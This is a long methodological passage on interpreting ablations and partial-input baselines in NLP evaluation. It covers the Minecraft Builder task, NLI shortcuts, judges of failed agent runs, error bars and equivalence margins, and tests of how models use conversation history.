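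O'Connor and Andreas also ran the fixed-model version for comparison. They trained a model on intact text, with some of the earlier text replaced by padding so that padding would not be new to the model at test time, and then altered the text at test time. Shuffling within groups of three did little harm under either method. Deleting words made the fixed model's predictions much worse but did little harm to the retrained models. Most of the fixed model's drop probably came from a text format it had not been trained on, so someone who saw only that result could easily conclude, wrongly, that words like "the" and "of" from several hundred tokens back are important for prediction.

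For later tokens, the models that received only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted better than the model that received the intact text, even though deleting words can't add information. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the intact-text model overfitted to accidental patterns in its training text, and that the shortened text contained fewer of them. A reduced input can therefore match the full context because the full-context model was trained poorly. This is a particular worry with small datasets and long inputs, and the Minecraft corpus has both.

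Retraining also takes a lot of compute. The Wikipedia experiments required roughly 100 training runs, with two random starting points for each reported result. To test single words this way, Ethayarajh and colleagues would have had to train a new model for every word in the vocabulary, so they instead deleted words from the input of a fixed model.

### Partial-input baselines

Researchers use partial-input baselines to check a dataset. They train a new model on only part of each input and test whether that part is sufficient to predict the label. The best-known examples are the hypothesis-only models for natural language inference. In SNLI, people wrote hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and their writing habits made the labels predictable from the hypotheses. For instance, contradictions often contained words such as "no" and "sleeping".

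Prompting an existing model with the partial input is quicker than training a new one, but it can greatly underestimate how well that input predicts the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-4B only the answer choices from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten choices per question, where chance accuracy is 10%. The model picked the right choice 23% of the time when they only prompted it, and 41% after they fine-tuned it on choices without questions.

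GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a test in which models pick the most plausible continuation of a text. Its creators selected items to reduce shortcuts in the answer choices, and models prompted with only the choices did score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But by fine-tuning on only the choices, Chandak and colleagues reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The lower prompted scores had misled GoldenSwag's creators, because their selection left cues that a model could learn through fine-tuning.

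Even these scores are lower limits, because a better classifier might score higher. A low score is even weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues showed this with code words that revealed the label only when both halves of the input were read together.

A high score shows that the partial input predicts the label, but the model may have reached the label through legitimate reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines the written reasoning of models that receive only the choices. Some models exploit shallow patterns, such as one choice being unlike the others. Others infer what the missing question probably was and then answer it, which requires some of the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test.

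### Do models trained on the full input use the cue?

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) write that above-chance results on partial input suggest that models learn to exploit the cues in it. Srikanth and Rudinger later showed, by editing premises, that a model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis may not exploit those cues.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* tests such a model by taking pairs for which it predicts entailment or contradiction and replacing each premise with one from a random other example. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow the premise "The dog barked". The two sentences are unrelated, so the right label is almost always neutral. The attentiveness score is the share of these pairs on which the model changes its prediction. Since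 the new premise is an ordinary sentence, the input remains in the usual format.

On MNLI, a larger inference dataset, the best hypothesis-only model reached 61.7% accuracy, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Twelve models trained on the full input had attentiveness scores from 46.9% to 81.8%, which means that many of their predictions stayed the same when a change of premise should have changed them. On datasets of questions about passages, partial-input models beat the most common answer by even more, 32 to 71 percentage points, yet models trained on the full input scored above 95% for attentiveness. A strong partial-input baseline therefore did not show whether models trained on the full input used the shortcut heavily or hardly at all.

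Two models can have the same accuracy on the same dataset but differ in attentiveness. T5-large, a language model from Google, scored 89.3% on MNLI with an attentiveness of 71.5%. The researchers trained another copy after adding randomly mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to the data. Its accuracy was also 89.3%, but its attentiveness was 99.7%. A hypothesis-only baseline would give the same score for both models.

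A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would do very well on the test, since random pairs share few. The test also fails on datasets where randomly paired sentences can still be related. SNLI's sentences are based on image captions, many of which mention a man or a woman who could be the same person. Only 70% of the swapped SNLI pairs that the researchers inspected were neutral, so they left SNLI out.

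### Judges of failed agent runs

In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao applied both kinds of test to a newer task, in which a language model, called the judge, reads the log of a failed agent run and names the step that caused the failure. Doing this properly should require comparing steps. For example, if the agent says at one step that a book is ready to be placed, the judge has to notice that an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there.

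One part of the audit used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. The benchmark's creators had made each run fail by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at a single step. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step without seeing any of the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which received the whole log, found it in 58.8%. On 3,276 runs of a different agent, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time.

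So a model can predict the labels without comparing steps. The mistakes may be plain enough for a careful reader to spot in the faulty steps alone, or the inserted instruction may have left traces in the wording. The audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Another, cruder cue in ALFAgent's logs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. To see which judges used this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error.

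| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost with reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The two figures for each Qwen model come from separate training runs. The added text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. It lowered the word-counting classifier's score by 9.0 points, although that classifier can't detect where reasoning stops. The disruption from extra text therefore explains at most about 9 of the points that the fine-tuned judges lost. The rest of the loss came from a cue that the judges learned to use during fine-tuning.

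Xu and Gao also checked whether the judges' answers moved with the cue to the new last step. For the fine-tuned judges, at most 8.4% did. In most of their wrong answers, these judges picked a different step after the error. A model can depend on a cue without following it to its new position, so this check alone could miss the dependence, and it makes sense to report the change in accuracy as well.

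### The Builder's position

Qwen3-8B barely used the end of the reasoning before fine-tuning but relied on it heavily afterwards. Training data can also change how much a model relies on information that a task requires, as in the Minecraft task.

Suppose a red block stands at coordinates (0, 1, 0), and the Architect asks for a blue block to the left of it. The blue block belongs at (1, 1, 0) if the Builder is facing one way and at (−1, 1, 0) if the Builder is facing the opposite way. Nebula had to predict the location without being given the Builder's position or direction. Earlier moves might give a hint, but the Builder can turn round at any time.

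In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar and colleagues added a line of text with the Builder's coordinates and direction. They also changed the training data, adding 37,583 items from synthetic dialogues to 14,836 from human dialogues. They had produced the 14,836 from an original 3,709 by paraphrasing messages, swapping colours and rotating structures. To create the synthetic dialogues, a program placed an imaginary Builder, calculated which blocks would appear to its left, right, front or back, and filled in templates such as "put a yellow block behind the orange one". In these dialogues, the Architect's words exactly match the Builder's direction.

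They fine-tuned a separate Llama-3-8B for each combination and tested all four on human dialogues. The scores are F1 percentages on a cleaned-up test set with a revised metric, which is why the retrained Nebula scores 47.0 here instead of the original 39.2.

| Training data | Without position | With position | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | 47.0 | 47.6 | 0.6 |
| Human and synthetic dialogues | 47.8 | 52.5 | 4.7 |

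The Builder's position looks nearly useless when the model is trained only on human data, but it raises the score on the same test items by almost five points when the synthetic data are added. Without the position, the synthetic data also look nearly useless, raising the score by only 0.8 points. The formula for two pieces of context gives an interaction of 52.5 − 47.8 − 47.6 + 47.0 = 4.1 points, although one of the "pieces" here is a set of training examples.

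The scores have no uncertainty estimates, so the gains of 0.6 and 0.8 could be due to chance. The 0.8 gain is harder to dismiss as chance because the same pattern appears much more strongly on three synthetic test sets.

| Synthetic test | Human data, without and with position | Human and synthetic data, without and with position |
|---|---|---|
| Single blocks in random places | 33.3 → 32.0 | 43.8 → 82.3 |
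| Shapes, built a few blocks at a time | 49.5 → 49.7 | 75.5 → 93.4 |
| Whole shapes in one instruction | 31.9 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 84.9 |

The position matters in these tests because the program used it to choose the words. The model trained only on human dialogues still gained nothing from it. The right numbers were in its input, but it hadn't learned to turn them into left and right.

Jayannavar and colleagues realised that something was missing when Llama scored lower than an older model. Trained on the combined data without the position, Llama scored 43.8 on the test with random blocks. The 2020 Neural Builder, which had always received the position, scored 63.6 after training on the same data. When an older, weaker model does better with a richer input, it is a good sign that the newer model lacks information.

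The experiment doesn't establish which feature of the synthetic data made the difference. It could be the exact spatial language, the simplicity of the dialogues or just the larger number of examples. This hardly matters for interpreting ablations, since each explanation would be about training and not about whether a builder needs to know which way is left.

### "Not necessary" after too little training

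A researcher with only the human dialogues would have found 47.0 without the position and 47.6 with it, and might reasonably have reported that the position was unnecessary. That would have been about right for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on those 14,836 items, but false as a claim about the task or about what Llama-3-8B can use. The model that scored 52.5 belongs to the same class of models and was tested on the same human items, so training on the human dialogues alone had failed to produce that model.

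If a model trained with the piece clearly beats an equally well-trained model without it, the piece contains information that such models can use on this data. A tie is harder to interpret, because the piece may be useless or redundant, or training may not have taught the model to use it.

A positive control can help tell these cases apart. The researcher builds a small test designed to require the piece, like the random blocks, and checks whether the model trained with the piece does better there. If it doesn't, as with 33.3 and 32.0, the tie on real data is no evidence against the piece. The researcher can also train on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the gain is still growing, that suggests the verdict would change with more examples.

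The same doubt applies to the conversation before the narrative arc, which seemed to add only 0.012 to the F1 score. Builders may rarely need it, or the corpus may be too small to teach a model how to use it. A positive control could use generated dialogues in which the Architect names a structure ("that's the bell") and two arcs later asks for something on top of the bell. If the whole-history model did no better than the arc-trained model on those dialogues, the small gap on human dialogues would be very weak evidence about the value of earlier conversation.

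### Sufficient compared with what?

Matching a weak baseline is weak evidence that the reduced input is sufficient. In the Minecraft study, both the whole-history model and the arc-trained model lacked the Builder's position, so neither could reliably place a block to the left of another. Their similar scores may partly reflect errors that more dialogue would not have fixed.

Adding the position could make the earlier conversation more useful to a model that misplaces fewer blocks. It could also make the conversation less useful if the whole-history model had been using earlier moves to guess which way the Builder was facing.

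The baseline also lacked the worldstate. The arc-trained model received this list of blocks, while the whole-history model had to infer it from a long series of placements and removals. The list adds no Shannon information to a complete record of moves, but it may make the information easier to use. When Jayannavar and colleagues added a list of standing blocks to their best model's input, its score on human dialogues rose from 52.5 to 53.0, while its scores on the shorter synthetic dialogues stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that tracking the blocks is harder in long dialogues.

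Half a point from single training runs is weak evidence, but the gap that Chaturvedi and colleagues treat as negligible is only 1.2 points, measured with the older metric. If a list of blocks would have improved the whole-history model, their comparison understates what the earlier conversation contributes. A fairer test would give both models the list, the Builder's position and the synthetic training data, and vary only how much of the conversation they receive.

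## Scoring the difference

The gap between two inputs' scores depends partly on the scoring rule, even when the inputs differ only in how much of the conversation they contain. A strict rule can make a piece of context look important when it only helps the model match one person's arbitrary choice. It can also give zero to both a nearly correct prediction and a completely wrong one.

### When several answers are right

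Suppose an Architect asks for a red tower of three blocks in a corner. Any of the four corners will do, and the human Builder picks one. A model builds the same tower in a different corner. Each has made three net placements, but none of them match in both colour and cell, so

F1 = 2 × 0 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0

The tower would have scored 1 in the recorded corner. A model that builds perfect towers in random corners averages 0.25. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the corner example to argue that the metric is unfair. When Jayannavar and colleagues introduced the metric in 2020, they warned that it gives only a lower bound on performance, since a request to place one block next to another can have four equally good answers.

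Now suppose this Builder tends to work on the left side of the board. A model with the whole history can learn this habit, choose between the two left corners and average 0.5. A model with only the instruction still averages 0.25. Withholding the history halves the score, although both models do what the Architect asked. The claim about the dataset is true because the history helps to predict the record, but carrying out the instruction doesn't require it.

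Strict F1 can also miss an effect. In an example from *BAP v2*, the Architect asks for another red block one cell below and to the left of the last one. Nebula places a single red block, but two cells below, and scores 0. If the colour had come from an earlier remark and a researcher withheld it, Nebula might put a blue block in the same wrong cell and score 0 again, even though the remark had affected its action. For cases like this, Jayannavar and colleagues also score parts of an action separately. Nebula gets 79.2% when only the type of move and the colour have to match, but 47.7% when only the location has to. Because Nebula puts so many blocks in the wrong place, strict F1 will miss much of what the context contributes to colour.

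Scoring by the number of changes needed to turn the model's structure into the human's has a worse flaw, because it penalizes a misplaced block twice as much as a missing one. A misplaced block must be removed and then placed correctly, while a missing block only has to be placed. A model that stopped building when it lost its context could therefore appear to improve.

Net-action F1 also gives large builds more weight because it pools counts across items. Suppose a test has two items, one with a single recorded block and one with nine, and the model always places the right number of blocks. With an earlier remark in its input, the model gets the single block and three of the nine right. Without the remark, it misses the single block and still gets three of the nine. Pooled F1 falls from 0.40 to 0.30, while the average of the two items' F1 scores falls from 0.67 to 0.17. The choice between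 pooling and averaging matters for this corpus because the Builder's turns vary widely in length, with a mean of 4.3 actions and a standard deviation of 4.5 in the development set.

### A cleaner test set

For *BAP v2*, Jayannavar and colleagues had annotators go through all 1,616 test items. They removed 461 of them and corrected 149, leaving 1,155.

Most of the removed items, 418, had an unclear context. Sometimes the Architect had asked for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving a size or colour, and sometimes the Builder had moved blocks without a new instruction. In the other 43, the Builder had made a mistake that the researchers couldn't repair from the log. Most of the 149 corrections were to work that a message had interrupted, and for these the researchers substituted the correct structure the Builder reached soon afterwards.

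Interruptions can make the recorded answer wrong. In a game that Chaturvedi and colleagues quote, the Architect wants a yellow block beside the third block of a column. The Builder puts it beside the fourth and asks, "there?" The item ends at that question, so the recorded answer is the fourth level, and a model that follows the instruction scores 0.

The new metric, called fairer F1, deals with some of the arbitrary choices. It applies to 84 items where the board is empty and the Architect describes a structure without fixing its position. Before scoring, a program slides the model's structure across the ground and turns it in steps of 90 degrees to find the best match with the human's. A tower that matches the human's would then score 1 wherever it stood on the board. On a board that already has blocks, the metric is as strict as before, on the grounds that a clear instruction there usually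 has only one reading. The cleaner test set and the new metric together raised the Neural Builder's score from 21.1% to 27.3%.

Unclear items bring the score gap in an ablation closer to zero. If nobody has said how big the rectangle should be, the model has to guess whether or not it sees the withheld text, and on average it will do about equally badly either way. Unclear items make up 26% of the original test set. If the gap on them is zero, an average gap of 0.012 over all items means about 0.016 on the clear ones, and 0.038 means about 0.051. Unclear items therefore make a reduced input look more nearly sufficient and a withheld piece look less necessary. They also add noise, since a lucky guess can raise the score on either input.

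Cleaning can introduce bias, depending on what the annotators read. Here they worked through each dialogue in order, so they judged each item knowing what came before it but not what came after. If they had read only the current narrative arc, they would have discarded the items that depend on earlier conversation as "unclear". The arc would then have looked sufficient because of how the researchers chose the items.

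### Is the drop larger than noise?

A claim of necessity needs a drop that is too large to be a quirk of the items in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two scores item by item, then calculating

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of items)

95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard error

The interval gives the range of values for the true average drop that fit the data reasonably well. The true average is the average over all the similar items that could have been in the test. If the interval includes zero, the drop could be noise. Pairing the scores helps because an item that is hard with one input is usually hard with the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty.

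Chaturvedi and colleagues report no error bars or scores for individual items, so the calculations below are only illustrative. These calculations assume that F1 is a simple average over items, which it isn't, and that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. That is roughly the spread if 16% of items switched between 0 and 1 and the rest stayed the same.

When the arc-trained model received the short input instead of the full arc, its score on 254 items fell by 0.038. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √254, or 0.025, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.011 to 0.087. The drop could therefore be noise, or the true drop could be twice as large as the measured one.

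The result depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it were below about 0.31, the interval would exclude zero. A value that low is quite possible, because the same model made both sets of predictions from overlapping inputs and may often have produced the same blocks. Anyone with the individual scores could quickly calculate the actual standard deviation and check whether the interval excludes zero.

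A test of this size was also unlikely to give a clear answer. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that is really there, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.07 here. If the true drop were 0.038, an experiment with 254 items would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take

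(2.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.038)² ≈ 870 items

Low power can also make significant results overstate the true drop. With 254 items, the interval excludes zero only when the observed drop reaches 0.049, so if the true drop is 0.038, every significant result overstates it. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, cites evidence that many standard language test sets are too small to reliably detect the effects that papers report.

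### Is the loss smaller than a margin?

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two inputs are equally good. With only five items, a test would detect so few differences that almost any input would pass as sufficient. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about models that store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Developers often describe these models as equivalent to the originals, but of the 16 equivalence claims Singh audited, none had set a numerical margin in advance.

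An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss at least that large and one to rule out a gain at least that large. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For sufficiency, only the test for a loss matters, because a reduced input that does better is still sufficient.

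The whole-history model beat the arc-trained model by 0.012 on about 1,575 items. With the same assumed spread, the standard error is 0.010 and the 90% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.029. The arc and worldstate are therefore sufficient at a margin of 0.03 but not at 0.02. On the validation set, the gap was 0.035 on roughly 1,300 items. The interval runs from 0.017 to 0.053, so the sufficiency test fails at both margins.

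Choosing a margin of 0.03 after seeing that the interval ends at 0.029 would be cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also derived its margins from its data, and uses them only to rule out differences that large or larger. Similarly, the Minecraft test scores rule out a loss of 0.03 or more, given the assumptions, but nobody had decided beforehand that a smaller loss was unimportant.

Singh also gives a formula for how many items an equivalence test needs. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and 80% power, a margin of 0.03 requires about 1,100 items and a margin of 0.02 about 2,500, even if the two models are truly equal. The Minecraft test set is too small for the 0.02 margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, which may be why people prefer not to specify one.

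If the two claims use different standards, the same result can support both. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models for equivalent performance on logic puzzles in Korean and English, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 passed, yet four showed statistically detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. Suppose that withholding a remark lowers a model's score by 0.01, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.015. The interval excludes zero, so the remark is "necessary". It is also well below 0.03, so the rest of the context is "sufficient" without it. To avoid this, a researcher can require the whole interval to exceed the same margin before calling anything necessary. The 0.038 drop in the Minecraft study falls well short of that requirement at a margin of 0.03, since its interval begins below zero.

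A fixed margin is also too wide when the baseline is low. The Neural Builder with the simplest grid scored 0.118 with the shortest text and 0.146 with the longest. The gap of 0.028 is inside a margin of 0.03, although the longer text raised the score by almost a quarter. A better margin would be a share of what the full context adds over the "neither" condition, but nobody has measured that gain for the Minecraft models.

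Passing an equivalence test shows only that the score hardly changed. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to rate Korean translations of English documents. Some translations came from one system, while others mixed segments from several, so names or levels of politeness might change between segments. The average ratings were 86.1 out of 100 for the single-system translations and 86.9 for the mixed ones, a difference well within the 3-point margin set in advance.

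But when Kim and colleagues showed raters matched passages and asked which read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one in 87.3% of trials. Raters could easily notice the difference, but they had nowhere to record it on the rating form, which only had scores for individual segments. Without the second experiment, the equivalence result would have looked like evidence that coherence doesn't matter. Net-action F1 similarly fails to distinguish between a block one cell away from the right place and a block on the far side of the board, since both score 0.

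### Shared dialogues and single training runs

The intervals so far assume that every item is independent. The Minecraft test items come from only 133 dialogues, about 12 from each, and items from one dialogue share a target structure, two players and their vocabulary. If the Architect calls some blocks "the bell" and a model misidentifies those blocks, it may fail on several items in a row, so a dozen items from one dialogue provide less evidence than a dozen unrelated items.

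How much related items increase the standard error depends on the data. In Miller's tests on real models, allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading benchmark and 3 times as large on another. For groups of 12, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 11r), where r is the correlation between differences in the same group, so a correlation of 0.1 would raise it by 45%. The 254 items with long arcs may be worse affected, because several of them can come from the same arc. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole groups rather than single items, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of one question.

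Training adds another source of chance. A program sets some of a model's initial numbers at random and shuffles the training examples, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores from training runs that differed only in the seed varied about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test would suggest. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found large differences between five seeds on several standard language tasks.

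Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned their Minecraft models with 4-bit QLoRA, which compresses a model and trains a small set of added numbers. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports how much scores varied across three seeds for a much smaller model that writes database queries. The standard deviation was 0.015 with 4-bit QLoRA and 0.006 with 8-bit QLoRA. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and a different model on a different task may vary more or less. But if each Minecraft model's score had a standard deviation of 0.015, the gap between two identically trained models would have a standard deviation of 0.021, which is larger than the observed gap of 0.012.

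| What the interval allows for | 90% interval for the 0.012 gap | Inside a margin of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items | −0.005 to 0.029 | Yes |
| Correlation of 0.1 within dialogues | −0.012 to 0.036 | No |
| Independent items, training variation of 0.006 | −0.010 to 0.034 | No |
| Independent items, training variation of 0.015 | −0.027 to 0.051 | No |

So the arc passes at 0.03 only if both complications are negligible. One training run of each model on this test set can't establish sufficiency at a margin this tight, though the arc may still be sufficient. Several runs of each would help, and they are affordable for a model of 8 billion parameters.

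Differences between training runs can't explain the 0.038 drop, because the same trained model produced both scores from two different inputs. Still, a copy trained with a different seed might rely more or less on the beginning of the arc, so the result describes only one copy of the model.

### Averages and the items behind them

A small average loss can also come from large losses on a few items. Suppose that 2% of the Minecraft items, about 32 of them, depend on conversation from before the arc, and that F1 on those items falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without it. If nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.012, which equals the observed gap. The Builder would perform much worse when an Architect refers back to "the bell", and no equivalence test on the average would reveal it.

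Gains on some items can cancel out losses on others, leaving accuracy unchanged. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different items right in 128 of those 145. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, while 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Shortening a conversation could similarly change which items a model gets right with little or no change in accuracy.

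Ablation results are therefore more informative if they include the number of items that got better and the number that got worse, alongside the average and the changes between two runs of the unchanged input. If researchers have reason to expect that a minority of items depend on the removed context, such as instructions that mention a structure by name, they can mark those items before looking at any predictions and test them separately. Chaturvedi and colleagues did something similar when they selected the 254 items by arc length. A matching subset for sufficiency would contain the instructions that refer to something from before the arc, where the whole-history model should have its clearest advantage.

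## Tests on conversation history

A conversation's history is everything that came before the latest message. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tested whether models of that time used it. They trained three small models on each of four collections of dialogues to predict the next message from the earlier ones. The collections were everyday conversations, chats between people playing assigned characters, synthetic restaurant bookings, and a game in which two players work out which friend they have in common.

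At test time, Sankar and colleagues altered the conversation history in ten ways and left the models unchanged. Five alterations applied to whole messages: keeping only the last, dropping the first, dropping the last, shuffling them all and reversing their order. The other five applied to the words within every message: dropping the nouns, dropping the verbs, dropping a random 30% of words, shuffling the words and reversing their order.

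In most cases the models' perplexity, a measure of their uncertainty, hardly rose. A transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, had a perplexity of 28.73 on the everyday conversations, and shuffling the words in every message raised it by only 0.15. Another model produced the same reply, "How much is it?", to both the original and scrambled versions of an exchange between a shop assistant and a customer looking for a silk coat.

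The models evidently made little use of word order, since scrambling had so little effect. Unfamiliar input can't easily explain this result, because it usually makes a fixed model's predictions worse. The models may have been too weak to use word order, or it may rarely have helped with prediction in this data. For example, "How much is it?" is plausible in almost any shop, so even a perfect model would gain little from the details of the conversation.

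Some of the exceptions suggest that how much a model relies on the history depends on the data. When transformers received only the last message, their perplexity rose by 1.90 on the character chats, from 40.78, but by 20.11 on the mutual-friend game, from 10.63. Players in that game have to keep track of what they have told each other.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the model. On the restaurant bookings, a recurrent network, an older type of model that processes words one at a time, had a perplexity of 1.06, and the transformer had 1.07. Shuffling the messages raised the recurrent network's perplexity to about 42 and the transformer's to 1.45. The transformer predicted these dialogues almost as well while depending far less on their order, so most of the recurrent network's increase reflects how that model processes text.

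### Asking people which questions need the history

Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, found a direct way to tell an undemanding dataset from a weak model. They used VisDial, in which one person asks another ten questions about an image and a model must rank 100 candidate answers to each question. Some questions clearly depend on the earlier conversation. For example, "About how many?" makes sense only if you know the pair were discussing skiers.

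Agarwal and colleagues showed crowd-workers an image and a question, without the preceding conversation, and asked whether they could answer. Three workers judged each question, and the researchers kept the 885 on which at least two agreed. The workers could answer 594 of these (67%) confidently from the image and wanted to know what had been said earlier in the conversation for only 97 (11%). For most of the rest, they relied on common sense, guessed or couldn't tell.

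The true share may be somewhat higher, since people can't always tell that something is missing. "Is he wearing a hat?" looks answerable if one man stands in the foreground, even if the pair had been talking about a boy behind him. The conversation might also have clarified some of the questions on which workers guessed.

The researchers then compared a model trained without the history with four models that combined the history with the question and the image in different ways. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give credit for every acceptable answer.

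| Model | All questions | The 97 that need history |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 70.82 | 58.65 |
| History joined to the question as text | 70.81 | 61.42 |
| History used to interpret the question | 71.32 | 62.92 |
| History matched to the image first | 72.00 | 60.63 |
| History and image processed separately | 72.22 | 59.89 |

Using the history to interpret the question added only 0.5 points over all questions but 4.3 points on the 97 where people said they needed the history. The average gain is small mostly because VisDial rarely requires the history. The model with the best overall score gained only 1.2 points on those 97 questions, so it was not the best at using the history there. With so few questions, though, the order of the four history models is uncertain.

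History makes a larger difference on a stricter score that counts only the recorded answer. Before a final round of training, the model without history ranked that answer first for 46% of all questions, and the model that used history to interpret the question did so for 51%. On the score that accepts any correct answer, the same two models were only 0.2 points apart. Earlier answers may show how a person tends to phrase things, which would help a model choose between "No" and "Nope". If so, the history helps to predict the recorded answer without helping to answer the question, like the Minecraft Builder's preference for one side of the board.

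### One instruction over several turns

Agarwal and colleagues looked for questions that people couldn't answer without the history. Researchers now more often test whether the history, especially the part the model wrote itself, harms the model's performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) splits complete instructions into pieces that a user reveals one at a time.

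One example is a problem that asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first turn asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A second language model plays the user and reveals the other facts over the following turns, choosing which comes next. If the melting comes last, the tested model may already have answered "three hours."

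Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and database queries. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several turns, even though they counted each model's best answer from any turn. To test whether the rewording caused the drop, they also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their score on the original instructions.

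That control is worth repeating for each new system. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran a similar comparison on systems that look up documents before answering. Some systems lost performance as soon as the question became a set of clues, while others lost it only when the clues arrived over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

By the final turn, the user has provided the same facts in both versions, but the split version spreads them across turns and includes the model's own replies in the context. On four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues also tested a recap, a last message that repeats every fact. GPT-4o solved 59.1% of the instructions in the split version without the recap, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when it received the bulleted list with no earlier conversation.

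The comparison between 76.6% and 90.9% understates the problem. A conversation ends when the model answers correctly, so only the unsolved 40.9% reached the recap, and GPT-4o solved about 43% of those. These may have been the hardest instructions, but even if they included every instruction GPT-4o failed with the list alone, it would still have solved 78% of them from the list. The recap made the earlier conversation redundant, but something in that conversation apparently kept GPT-4o from the answer. The recap also included a statement that the model's previous answers were wrong, which may have contributed.

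These conversations are artificial, and the simulated user always provides every fact by the end. Laban and colleagues describe them as a stress test. Real users change the subject or lose patience, which affects how much of the history a model needs.

### Shorter histories in real chats

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tests Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 on 350 real conversations, each with five to ten exchanges. From the second exchange onwards, each model answered the user's message with the full history and, separately, with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer and chose the better one or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. On a sample of 80 comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers 74 times on quality and 75 times on topic.

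| History in the input | Models comparable on topic | Models comparable on quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* counts a reduced history as "comparable" to the full one if the confidence intervals for the two win rates overlap or lie no more than 10 percentage points apart. The win rates themselves can differ by more than 10 points, so this criterion is looser than an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Still, a history of summaries often did better than the full history. It also made the answers about 25% shorter, because models that saw their full earlier replies tended to repeat them.

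The replies in the main experiment came from the original logs, so most were written by models other than the one being tested. A further run used each model's own replies in its history instead. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B then did better with only the user's messages than with the full history. The result of a test can therefore depend on whether the history contains recorded replies or the tested model's own.

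The structure of the chats explains part of the result. GPT-5 also sorted the users' later messages, and it classified 36.4% as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on earlier work, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change. In one conversation, a user who had asked for citations wrote only that the second one didn't work, which a model can't act on without the earlier reply that lists the citations.

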